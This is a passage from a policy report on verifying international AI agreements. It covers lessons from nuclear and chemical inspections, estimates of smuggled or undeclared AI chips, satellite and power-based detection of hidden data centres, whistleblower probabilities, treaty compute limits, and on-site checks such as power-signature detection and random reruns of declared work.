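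Iran argues that it cannot open its sites while Trump publicly threatens to bomb them again. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The timing makes this argument effective, because the first attack came a day after the Board's finding and the second a day after the IAEA circulated a report that it could not verify Iran's stock. Governments plan operations of this size for much longer than a day, so the findings are unlikely to have caused the attacks, but a state in Iran's position has little reason to make that distinction. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it condemned the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

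### Whether access, incentives or detectability mattered most

Detectability explains how soon outsiders noticed a programme better than it explains how the case ended. Outsiders found Natanz and Fordow before the centrifuges ran, whereas the Soviet programme went on for many years before a defector described it. But North Korea's declaration was the easiest to prove false, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Inspectors found Syria's hidden bombs in 2026, although the bombs were no easier to see then than in 2016.

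Inspection succeeded in South Africa in 1991, Syria after Assad and Iran in the first years of the 2015 agreement. In each case, the government gave inspectors wide access and expected to gain from doing so. Both conditions were missing in the unsuccessful periods, so the comparison cannot establish whether access or incentives matter more.

Cases where inspectors' access and the government's incentives diverged are more informative. South Africa dismantled its bombs between 1989 and 1991 with no inspector present, because its government no longer wanted them. Iraq's government lied to inspectors who had sweeping rights, and the country ended up almost disarmed but widely disbelieved. It seems most likely that incentives largely determine what a state does with its capability, while access determines what others can know about it. An AI agreement that had to reassure rivals would need both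 access and incentives to comply.

Incentives also affect how much access inspectors get. Syria opened its files because a new government had no stake in the old one's weapons. Iran reduced monitoring after it lost the sanctions relief it had bargained for, and refused visits to bombed sites after the attacks. North Korea had accepted the IAEA's right to ask for a special inspection, but inspectors still did not get in. Negotiators who concentrate on inspection rights may therefore be working on the part of the problem that is easiest to write into a treaty.

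Threats of force worked for weapons that a government was prepared to give up. Syria surrendered its main chemical stockpile under threat but kept some chemical bombs despite later strikes. In Iran, force severely damaged the nuclear facilities but also led to inspectors losing most of their access, and they still cannot account for the uranium.

One weakness of the conclusion about incentives is that historians infer most governments' motives mainly from what they did, so saying that South Africa disclosed its programme because it wanted to is almost circular. In 1991 a suspicious observer could have argued that the government wanted sanctions lifted and meant to keep one bomb in reserve. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to judge motives before knowing the outcome.

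Five cases are also very few. If each factor and each outcome is rated simply good or bad, a factor with no effect would still match all five outcomes by luck one time in 32. With three such factors, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about one in eleven. The real chance of a misleading fit is higher, because in most of these cases it is debatable whether access was wide or the outcome good.

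### Programmes that nobody discovered

These five programmes are known only because somebody found them or a government revealed them. A state that successfully hid a weapons programme and later closed it without telling anyone would not appear in the table. Small programmes are the most likely to be missing. In 2004, after accepting stricter rules on declarations, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

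Short programmes are also likely to be missing from the known cases. At the steady 5% monthly chance of discovery assumed earlier, outsiders would find about 2% of 12-day projects and 71% of 24-month ones. If states started equal numbers of each, only 3% of the discovered projects would be short, and a historian working from the discoveries would conclude that secret projects nearly always take years. The weapons programmes compared here did take years, so they provide little evidence of how often outsiders would detect a training run that lasts less than two weeks.

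Researchers can sometimes estimate how many programmes they have missed by comparing two independent sources. Suppose satellites have revealed ten hidden programmes and defectors eight, with four on both lists. Satellites found half the programmes that defectors described, so they presumably found half of all programmes. The total would be 20, of which 14 are known and six are not. The method fails when the sources depend on each other. If defectors tell satellite operators where to look, the lists overlap more and the estimate of hidden programmes is too low. The method also misses programmes invisible to both sources for the same reason, such as a small team in an ordinary building.

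Another distortion is that the best-documented mistakes by inspectors come mostly from states whose political systems changed. South Africa's government was preparing to hand over power when it disclosed its bombs, the Soviet Union collapsed, and Syria's and Iraq's rulers fell. North Korea's government and Iran's political system have survived, and nobody outside knows exactly what either still hides. If durable governments also keep secrets better, the historical record makes inspection look more effective than it is.

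The known cases also leave out some of inspection's successes. A government that considered a secret programme and dropped it for fear of discovery may have left only the minutes of a meeting, in an archive that is still closed. Leaving out these deterred violations makes inspection look less useful than it was, while leaving out undiscovered ones makes detection look too easy.

The deterrence condition depends on the share of all violations that others catch in time. If they caught five of ten, the share is 50%, and a penalty slightly larger than the gain would have been enough to deter. If they caught five of 50, the share is 10%, and the penalty would have had to exceed nine times the gain. Researchers can use case histories to help count the violations caught in time, but not to determine whether the total was ten or 50.

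## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Outsiders can estimate how many AI chips have been made because few companies make them, whereas nobody knows how many secret weapons programmes have existed. A search for undeclared hardware can therefore start by accounting for known production, as the search for weapons did in Iraq. Satellites, power records and human sources can then help find whatever is unaccounted for.

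### What ownership records can show

Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, to work out how many chips could be hidden. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a particular company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

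The bound is very rough, partly because knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. If a company is recorded as the lawful owner of 500,000 chips but keeps 20,000 of them in a building unknown to outsiders, those 20,000 would not be among the million unaccounted for. The bound is therefore more useful against a smuggler than against a government that can use its own companies' chips.

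The unit behind the figures is also unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten write about chips, but Epoch AI's changelog for the data describes a million H100-equivalents as around 5% of the total, so the 20.2 million are probably H100-equivalents. A newer chip can count as several H100-equivalents, so there would be fewer physical chips to find. An inspector with a list of serial numbers needs the number of chips, while a government worried about training runs needs their combined performance.

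The same log shows that an accounting error alone can change the remainder substantially. In April 2026, Epoch AI found it had failed to subtract the cloud company Oracle's Nvidia hardware from its estimate for "other" owners. Correcting the mistake removed about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the supposed upper bound on a hidden cluster. Inspectors would have better data if an agreement required manufacturers to hand over their sales records, but a 1% error would still amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

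### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions for years. Estimates of how many chips they have moved are the best available evidence of how much hardware can escape official records.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, which is about the lower end of Epoch's range. Anything above that depends on how much smuggling investigators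 missed.

Trade statistics provide a separate check, because the exporting and importing countries each record the shipment. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 100,000 of them. The true number is probably lower, since servers contain other expensive parts and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

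Investigators who search for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a US organisation that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also describes the complicated ownership of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. An inspector who found such a company in a register would still have to find out who controlled the chips.

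National totals are easier to check than individual shipments. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese AI companies need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power for their work. A colleague of the author had arrived at 2.7 million by counting shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign capacity. The author already knew that result and considers an estimate based on need less precise than a count of chips, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. The difference of 100,000 H100-equivalents between the two figures would also be a very large hidden cluster.

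Smugglers hid these chips from American officials, not necessarily from the Chinese government, and many of the chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres. They would become a residual capability only if China did not declare them. China could omit them by accident, since a company that bought smuggled chips has little reason to tell anyone. Suppose China declared its lawfully acquired chips and 290,000 smuggled ones. If smugglers had delivered 1.6 million, the declaration would be missing 1.3 million. Other states could not rule this out from the published estimates.

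### Buildings and cooling

Large numbers of chips have to be housed in buildings, which satellites can photograph. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, describes what a large data centre looks like from above. It usually has a very big hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of backup generators along the walls, an electrical substation, and cooling towers with large round fans. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Most of these features can be recognised in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, and a series of images shows how construction is progressing. In case studies of one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced.

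The report presents these features as guidelines, because data centres vary. In hot countries, for example, operators may put the substation indoors. The report also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the usual features. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or the power they use. FAS agrees that the images can't show chips inside a building, but thinks analysts can roughly estimate a site's capacity.

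Cooling equipment is the most useful sign, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and it changes with the size of the site:

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling equipment | Other places with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Metal smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
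| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

The cooling equipment for 10,000 H100s stands out because the chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

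Joshua Clymer (2025) tested a satellite image classifier on a sample of data centres. It found every one with a capacity above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss all four one time in 16. Perfect results on large sites can also be partly luck. If the sample had included 20 large sites, a classifier that misses one in ten would have found them all 12% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than any published.

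A classifier that finds every hidden site can still be useless for searching a whole country if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose a country has a million candidate buildings, ten of which are hidden data centres. If the classifier finds all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, inspectors get a list of 1,010 addresses. Visiting them all would take about 50 years under the draft agreement's quota of 20 challenge inspections a year, so inspectors would need other evidence to shorten the list.

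The cost of the images is a much smaller obstacle. Commercial suppliers charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. That is expensive for a research group but affordable for a government, and the larger powers have their own satellites. Satellites can also photograph a country without its permission, whereas a country can refuse to let drones and aircraft into its airspace.

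### Electricity

Most buildings use much less power at night, but a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Inspectors could use a utility's records to list all customers with this pattern and check which had an obvious explanation.

If inspectors looked only at sites using more than 10 megawatts, there might be few enough to check them all. Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use that much, and considered this an undercount because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors would also have to rule out factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 such mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres use more than 1 megawatt, as do many hospitals and cold stores with a steady load. A threshold of 100 kilowatts would include a large share of ordinary businesses.

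Power records complement satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If inspectors could use power records to rule out 95% of the 1,000 innocent buildings in the earlier example, they would have about 60 addresses left and could visit them all in three years. But the records belong to utilities in the inspected country, so its government would have to let inspectors see them and could control what they contain. This is one reason power monitoring is better suited to confirming that a cooperative state has overlooked nothing than to finding a determined violator.

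Other technical signals are of limited use in a search. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building's network, so monitoring the internet outside would reveal little. Instruments can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from cooling equipment and computers, including some underground, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site that inspectors have already located.

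### When a state tries to hide a site

All these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If a state does try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think other states cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They say the subject is under-investigated and the range of possibilities is very uncertain.

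One of the few detailed studies concerns the seabed, where a few companies have installed small data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents there. It concludes that only a well-resourced state could do it, with large extra costs and delays, and that hidden sites on land are more likely. Other states would be more likely to notice an underwater site during construction and maintenance than while it was running. Outsiders similarly discovered Iran's enrichment plants before the centrifuges ran.

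Maintenance is also a problem on land. Teague and colleagues point out that Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s suffered 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. Many faults in such clusters require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. A large hidden site would therefore need technicians, deliveries and spare parts, all of which increase the number of people who know about it.

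A violator might also split its chips among several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each contribute to one large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The effect on detection depends on how quickly the signs of a site fade as it gets smaller. Suppose other states have an 80% chance of finding one site with 10,000 chips. If they have a 15% chance of finding a site with 1,000, they also have an 80% chance of finding at least one of ten such sites. If the chance for each small site is only 5%, that falls to 40%. Finding one of the ten exposes only a tenth of the chips unless it leads investigators to the others.

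### People who know about the project

Human sources can reveal a data centre that looks like any other building from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images are only a supplement. The other three use technology in or attached to AI chips. Much of that technology still needs to be built or tested, while whistleblower programmes could start almost immediately.

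According to the paper, it is unclear how well any of the three human layers works. Whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on whether those people can lie convincingly. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could also abuse them. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but third parties find it hard to check their reports.

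A simple calculation shows how much depends on numbers and loyalty. If n people know about a project and each has a probability q of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it within a year, a project known to 500 people has a 92% chance of exposure in that time. With 50 people the chance is 22%, and with ten it is 5%. A project that needed only a very small staff would therefore be much safer from whistleblowers, even if its chips filled a large building.

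But 0.5% is a guess, and the true figure could be far lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme accumulated about 400,000 person-years of work before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. At one disclosure per 400,000 person-years, a project with 500 people would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for AI, since the Soviet Union rarely let its scientists travel and lower-ranking sources may have told Western intelligence something earlier. It also leaves out colleagues' influence on one another. A frightening security service keeps everyone quiet at once, and one successful defection may encourage others.

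Spies have penetrated some of the most secret projects in history. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts how they passed information about the plutonium bomb's design and uranium enrichment from the wartime Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Most were motivated by ideology. The project had to hire too many scientists too quickly to be selective, and several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies. A state hiding an AI project in peacetime could choose its staff more carefully. The political sympathies that motivated scientists to spy in the 1940s may have no equivalent today, although fear of what a secret AI might do could persuade some researchers to talk.

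Foreign companies that operate data centres are another source of information. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled public information about 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government could require those companies to report what their customers do, and their employees would notice unusual requests. No government would choose a foreign operator for a secret project, so such reports mainly reduce the number of places left to search. They would also help Washington far more than Beijing, which might want compensation for this in an agreement.

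### Combining the evidence

Each of these methods can fail. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares a combination of them to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If three methods each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Ten such methods would raise it to 97%. On this reasoning, inspectors could become almost certain by adding enough mediocre methods.

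In practice, the same circumstances often defeat several methods at once. Suppose half of all violators are good at hiding, so each method has a 5% chance of finding their sites, while the other half are careless, so each method has a 55% chance. Each method still finds 30% of hidden sites on average, but three together find 53% instead of 66%, and ten find 70% instead of 97%. Most of the missed sites belong to the skilled violators, who are probably the ones other states should worry about most.

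A site's small size has a similar effect. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, and for large sites this seems reasonable, since a building's appearance has little to do with how much electricity it uses. But a site with 100 chips needs only ordinary cooling, little power and few staff. All the signals are then weak at once, so combining them helps least at small sites, which is where inspectors most need it.

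False alarms also add up. If each of three independent methods leads to false accusations against 5% of innocent states in a year, about 14% will face at least one. Inspectors can avoid this by using one source to direct another. A whistleblower may know only the name of a town, and satellite images can then show which buildings there have unusual cooling equipment. The search is more accurate because the methods are not independent. National intelligence services already work this way, which is a good reason to give inspectors access to several kinds of evidence instead of assigning each to a separate body.

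Nobody has measured most of the probabilities used in such calculations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) selects 28 mechanisms, with a separate group for detecting covert projects, and ranks each group by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. States could replace some of this judgement with experiments. For example, they could ask a team to search a friendly country for small data centres whose locations are known but withheld from the team, and count how many it finds and how many warehouses it reports by mistake.

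### How soon a secret project might be found

Published estimates of discovery are mostly expert judgement as well. The most elaborate come from the AI Futures Project, a US research group whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China might agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. It estimates that if China started diverting chips a year before such a deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that both governments act competently.

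In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The group thinks other states would very likely discover a project of that size, but is less sure if they lack future technology such as much better lie detectors. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

Much of the group's optimism depends on covert projects being small relative to open ones. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report the claim that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. This is a good argument if the danger is that a violator takes the lead, but it is less reassuring if a certain level of capability is dangerous whoever reaches it, because 1%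 of the present world total is still about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

The earlier whistleblower figures show how uncertain any detection date must be. If 500 people each have a 0.5% chance per year of disclosing the project, the average wait is about five months. At the Soviet rate, it is 800 years. The real figure for an AI project is presumably between these, but the range is too wide to base a treaty on. It makes more sense to ask how long a hidden site would need to do something forbidden.

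### How the treaty's limit decides which sites matter

Proposed treaties set ceilings on training runs that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten list ceilings of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

Suppose each H100 works at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is 2.5 times slower than Scher and colleagues assume, and perhaps more realistic for a hidden site. A training run then takes the following time:

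| H100s at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s needs about eight years to exceed it. Even a 1% monthly chance of discovery would expose 62% of such projects before they finished, and the chips would be badly out of date by the end. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site exceeds it in three days, and even 100 chips can do so in about ten months. An inspectorate that can find every site above 10,000 H100s but few smaller ones could therefore enforce the 10²⁷ limit reasonably well but would struggle to enforce the 10²⁴ limit.

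The calculation also works in reverse. To complete a run of L FLOP in T seconds, a violator needs

N = L / (4 × 10¹⁴ × T)

Reaching a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a six-month run takes about 160 H100s. A limit of 10²⁵ takes 1,600, and 10²⁷ takes 160,000. Only the last number is above the size at which Clymer's classifier was reliable. Before agreeing on a limit, negotiators could use this calculation to work out what inspectors must be able to find, or to choose a limit that suits the inspectors they have.

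Some proposals also restrict how fast a group of chips may compute, which is closer to what inspectors can observe. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed. Aguirre would set the limit ten times higher. Satellites might find an undisguised violation of either limit. Both proposals would also require licences at much lower speeds, equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s respectively, and inspectors would have far more trouble finding unlicensed sites of that size.

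Even under a looser limit, the missing chips could be dangerous if there were enough of them. At the same speed, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks if they worked together. In one place they would use roughly 660 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. Spread over sites too small for satellites to recognise, they would need at least 66 buildings, would probably train much more slowly, and would involve many more people. States that chose a looser limit would depend both on records, which limit how many chips could be missing, and on satellites, which limit how many of those could be in one place.

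They would also be accepting more capable lawful models. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, companies could openly train models with a thousand times as much compute as the draft agreement allows. If someone copied the weights of such a model to a hidden site, its operators could use the model without doing a large training run, and the times in the table would no longer matter.

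## Checking work at declared data centres

Inspectors do not have to search for a declared data centre, but they still have to establish what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, divides this into several checks: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, and that the site's chips did nothing else. Finding undeclared data centres is a separate task with different methods. The paper concentrates on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so its methods may not suit an agreement that a few days of training could violate.

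### Four levels of access

How much inspectors can establish depends on what the state lets them see. Each level in the table includes the ones above it, and the second column assumes the methods work as intended.

| Access | What inspectors could rule out | What could remain hidden | What else inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside observation | A site much larger than the declared one | What the chips compute | Location, size and approximate power use |
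| Records of chips, power and work | Totals that do not fit together, and false entries if inspectors can test them | Work missing from the records | How busy the site is and perhaps whose work it runs |
| Installed sensors | Long periods of training in place of the declared work | Small or well-disguised amounts of work | Changes in activity from hour to hour |
| Resident inspectors who can shut machines down | Any work on chips that are switched off | Models and knowledge that have already left the site | Layout, equipment, staff and visitors |

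*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that states can already use physical inspections, but that these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers call this level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

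The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires continuous on-site verification. If the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. The state then loses the use of its hardware, so better verification methods would let an agreement permit more lawful AI.

### Comparing declared work with chips and power

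The simplest check is the compute accounting described earlier. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the hours in a month to get the most work the site could have done, then subtract the declared work.

At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 30-day month. Chips rarely come close to full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If the declared work accounts for 40% of the maximum, the other 60% could be waiting time or hidden work. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 4% of the maximum, so inspectors would have to know the expected efficiency of the declared work to within a few percentage points. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling among the unsolved research problems.

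Electricity provides a second limit, since every operation uses energy and inspectors can install a meter that the operator does not control. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work a meter would fail to exclude. In simplified form,

hidden work ≤ (E_high − E_low) / e,

where E_high and E_low are the most and the least energy that the declared work and the site's overheads could have used, and e is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The gap between E_high and E_low is wide, because the energy cost of an operation depends on details that a meter does not show, such as the number format.

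The three researchers measured these quantities on A100 chips, the generation before the H100. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in simpler number formats than the declared one.) This is a cautious upper bound, but they found a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity. When inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059 times capacity.

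If the 0.059 figure also held for the 10,000 H100s, inspectors still could not rule out about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month. That would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within the month, but exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP at the same rate would take about 55 years. Power accounting could therefore enforce a loose limit at a declared site of this size, but not a strict one.

### Recognising training by its power use

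Inspectors can also use power readings to tell what kind of work chips are doing. When many chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that answering customers' questions doesn't produce.

Four studies from 2026 tested this idea. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from sensors built into nine types of chip. An operator could falsify such readings, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used an external probe to measure the current flowing to a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Both studies used labelled examples to teach a program to distinguish training from other work, then tested it on new examples.

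*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used one H200 and an external probe, but gave the program examples of permitted work only. The program flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every disguise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

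| Study | Data | Result for undisguised training | Result for the most effective disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors, nine chip types | 98% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | All five-second windows detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected |
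| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% detected | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% in a day |

The studies did not test the same disguises, so the last column is not a ranking. Kimpson's recordings do not include the disguise that worked best against the two earlier detectors.

Kimpson also ran the detector continuously on a day of recordings in which training interrupted declared inference for between five seconds and four minutes at a time. The detector caught all 188 interruptions, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 such sensors would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

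The detector depends heavily on its reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the detector's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would soon notice that mistake, but they might not notice if the operator had secretly trained a model during the recordings, because the detector could then miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the detector with known training that closely resembles permitted work.

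An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector's alarm was on almost constantly during ordinary scientific calculations, which an operator might have forgotten to declare.

A meter for the whole building would be cheaper, and in the simulation two readings a second were enough. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation would mean about three false alarms a day, although a stricter test over a whole day reduced the rate to one in 1,000. In small experiments, an operator using the most effective disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model, so even an imperfect meter would slow a violator down. But nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre, and other machines with a regular cycle can also trigger it.

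### Rerunning random samples

Power readings may show that a chip was running a model, but not which model or for whom. To check that, inspectors can have another computer repeat some of the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes roughly the following procedure:

1. While the chips work, equipment at the site computes a hash of each record. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record.
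2. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.
3. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator supplies the matching records to a secure room. They include the model, its input and the output that the operator claims it produced.
5. A computer in the room receives the model and the input and repeats the work. It does not receive the claimed output, so it cannot simply copy it.
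6. A simpler, more trustworthy device compares the two outputs.

If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 checks. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for 100,000. Under the deterrence condition used earlier, a 95% chance of timely detection would deter a violator if the penalty were more than a nineteenth of the gain.

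Cankaya emphasises that the number of checks need not grow with the amount of computing, which is true if the share of false records stays the same. But a treaty limit is a fixed amount of training, which is a smaller share of the work at a larger site. Suppose records cover equal amounts of compute and chips run at 40% of full speed. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 10% of a month's work for 10,000 H100s, and 30 checks would probably find it. For a million H100s it would be 0.1%, and inspectors would need about 3,100 checks for the same chance of finding it.

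The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If it did so only half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks would fall from 95% to 78%.

An honest rerun may fail to match as well. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and chips vary the order depending on how many requests they process together. If one honest rerun in 1,000 failed for this reason, 300 checks would produce at least one false mismatch 26% of the time. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the chip type, the software, the arrangement of the chips and the number of requests in each batch, so that another computer can reproduce the calculation exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, but the software is not yet efficient.

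Some mismatches would still occur. An agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a deliberate violation, but a violator could escape detection if they dismissed every one as a technical fault. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

#### Complete records

The 95% figure holds only if the records are complete. Suppose an operator omits 1% of the site's work from the records and describes the rest truthfully. None of the records is false, so p is zero, and inspectors could check every one without finding the omission. Random sampling tests whether the declared work is real, but inspectors need another method to establish that there was no undeclared work.

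The checks also have to be frequent. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a monthly audit might find a violation weeks after the training had finished. Sensors react much faster, and inspectors could use them to decide which records to check first, as long as they also kept checking records at random.

### Monitoring network traffic

One way to make the records more complete is to monitor all data entering or leaving the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable between the chips and the outside world. The device hashes the traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself. When inspectors pick a hash, the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared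 work it belongs to. Outgoing data that no declared work could have produced would suggest a violation.

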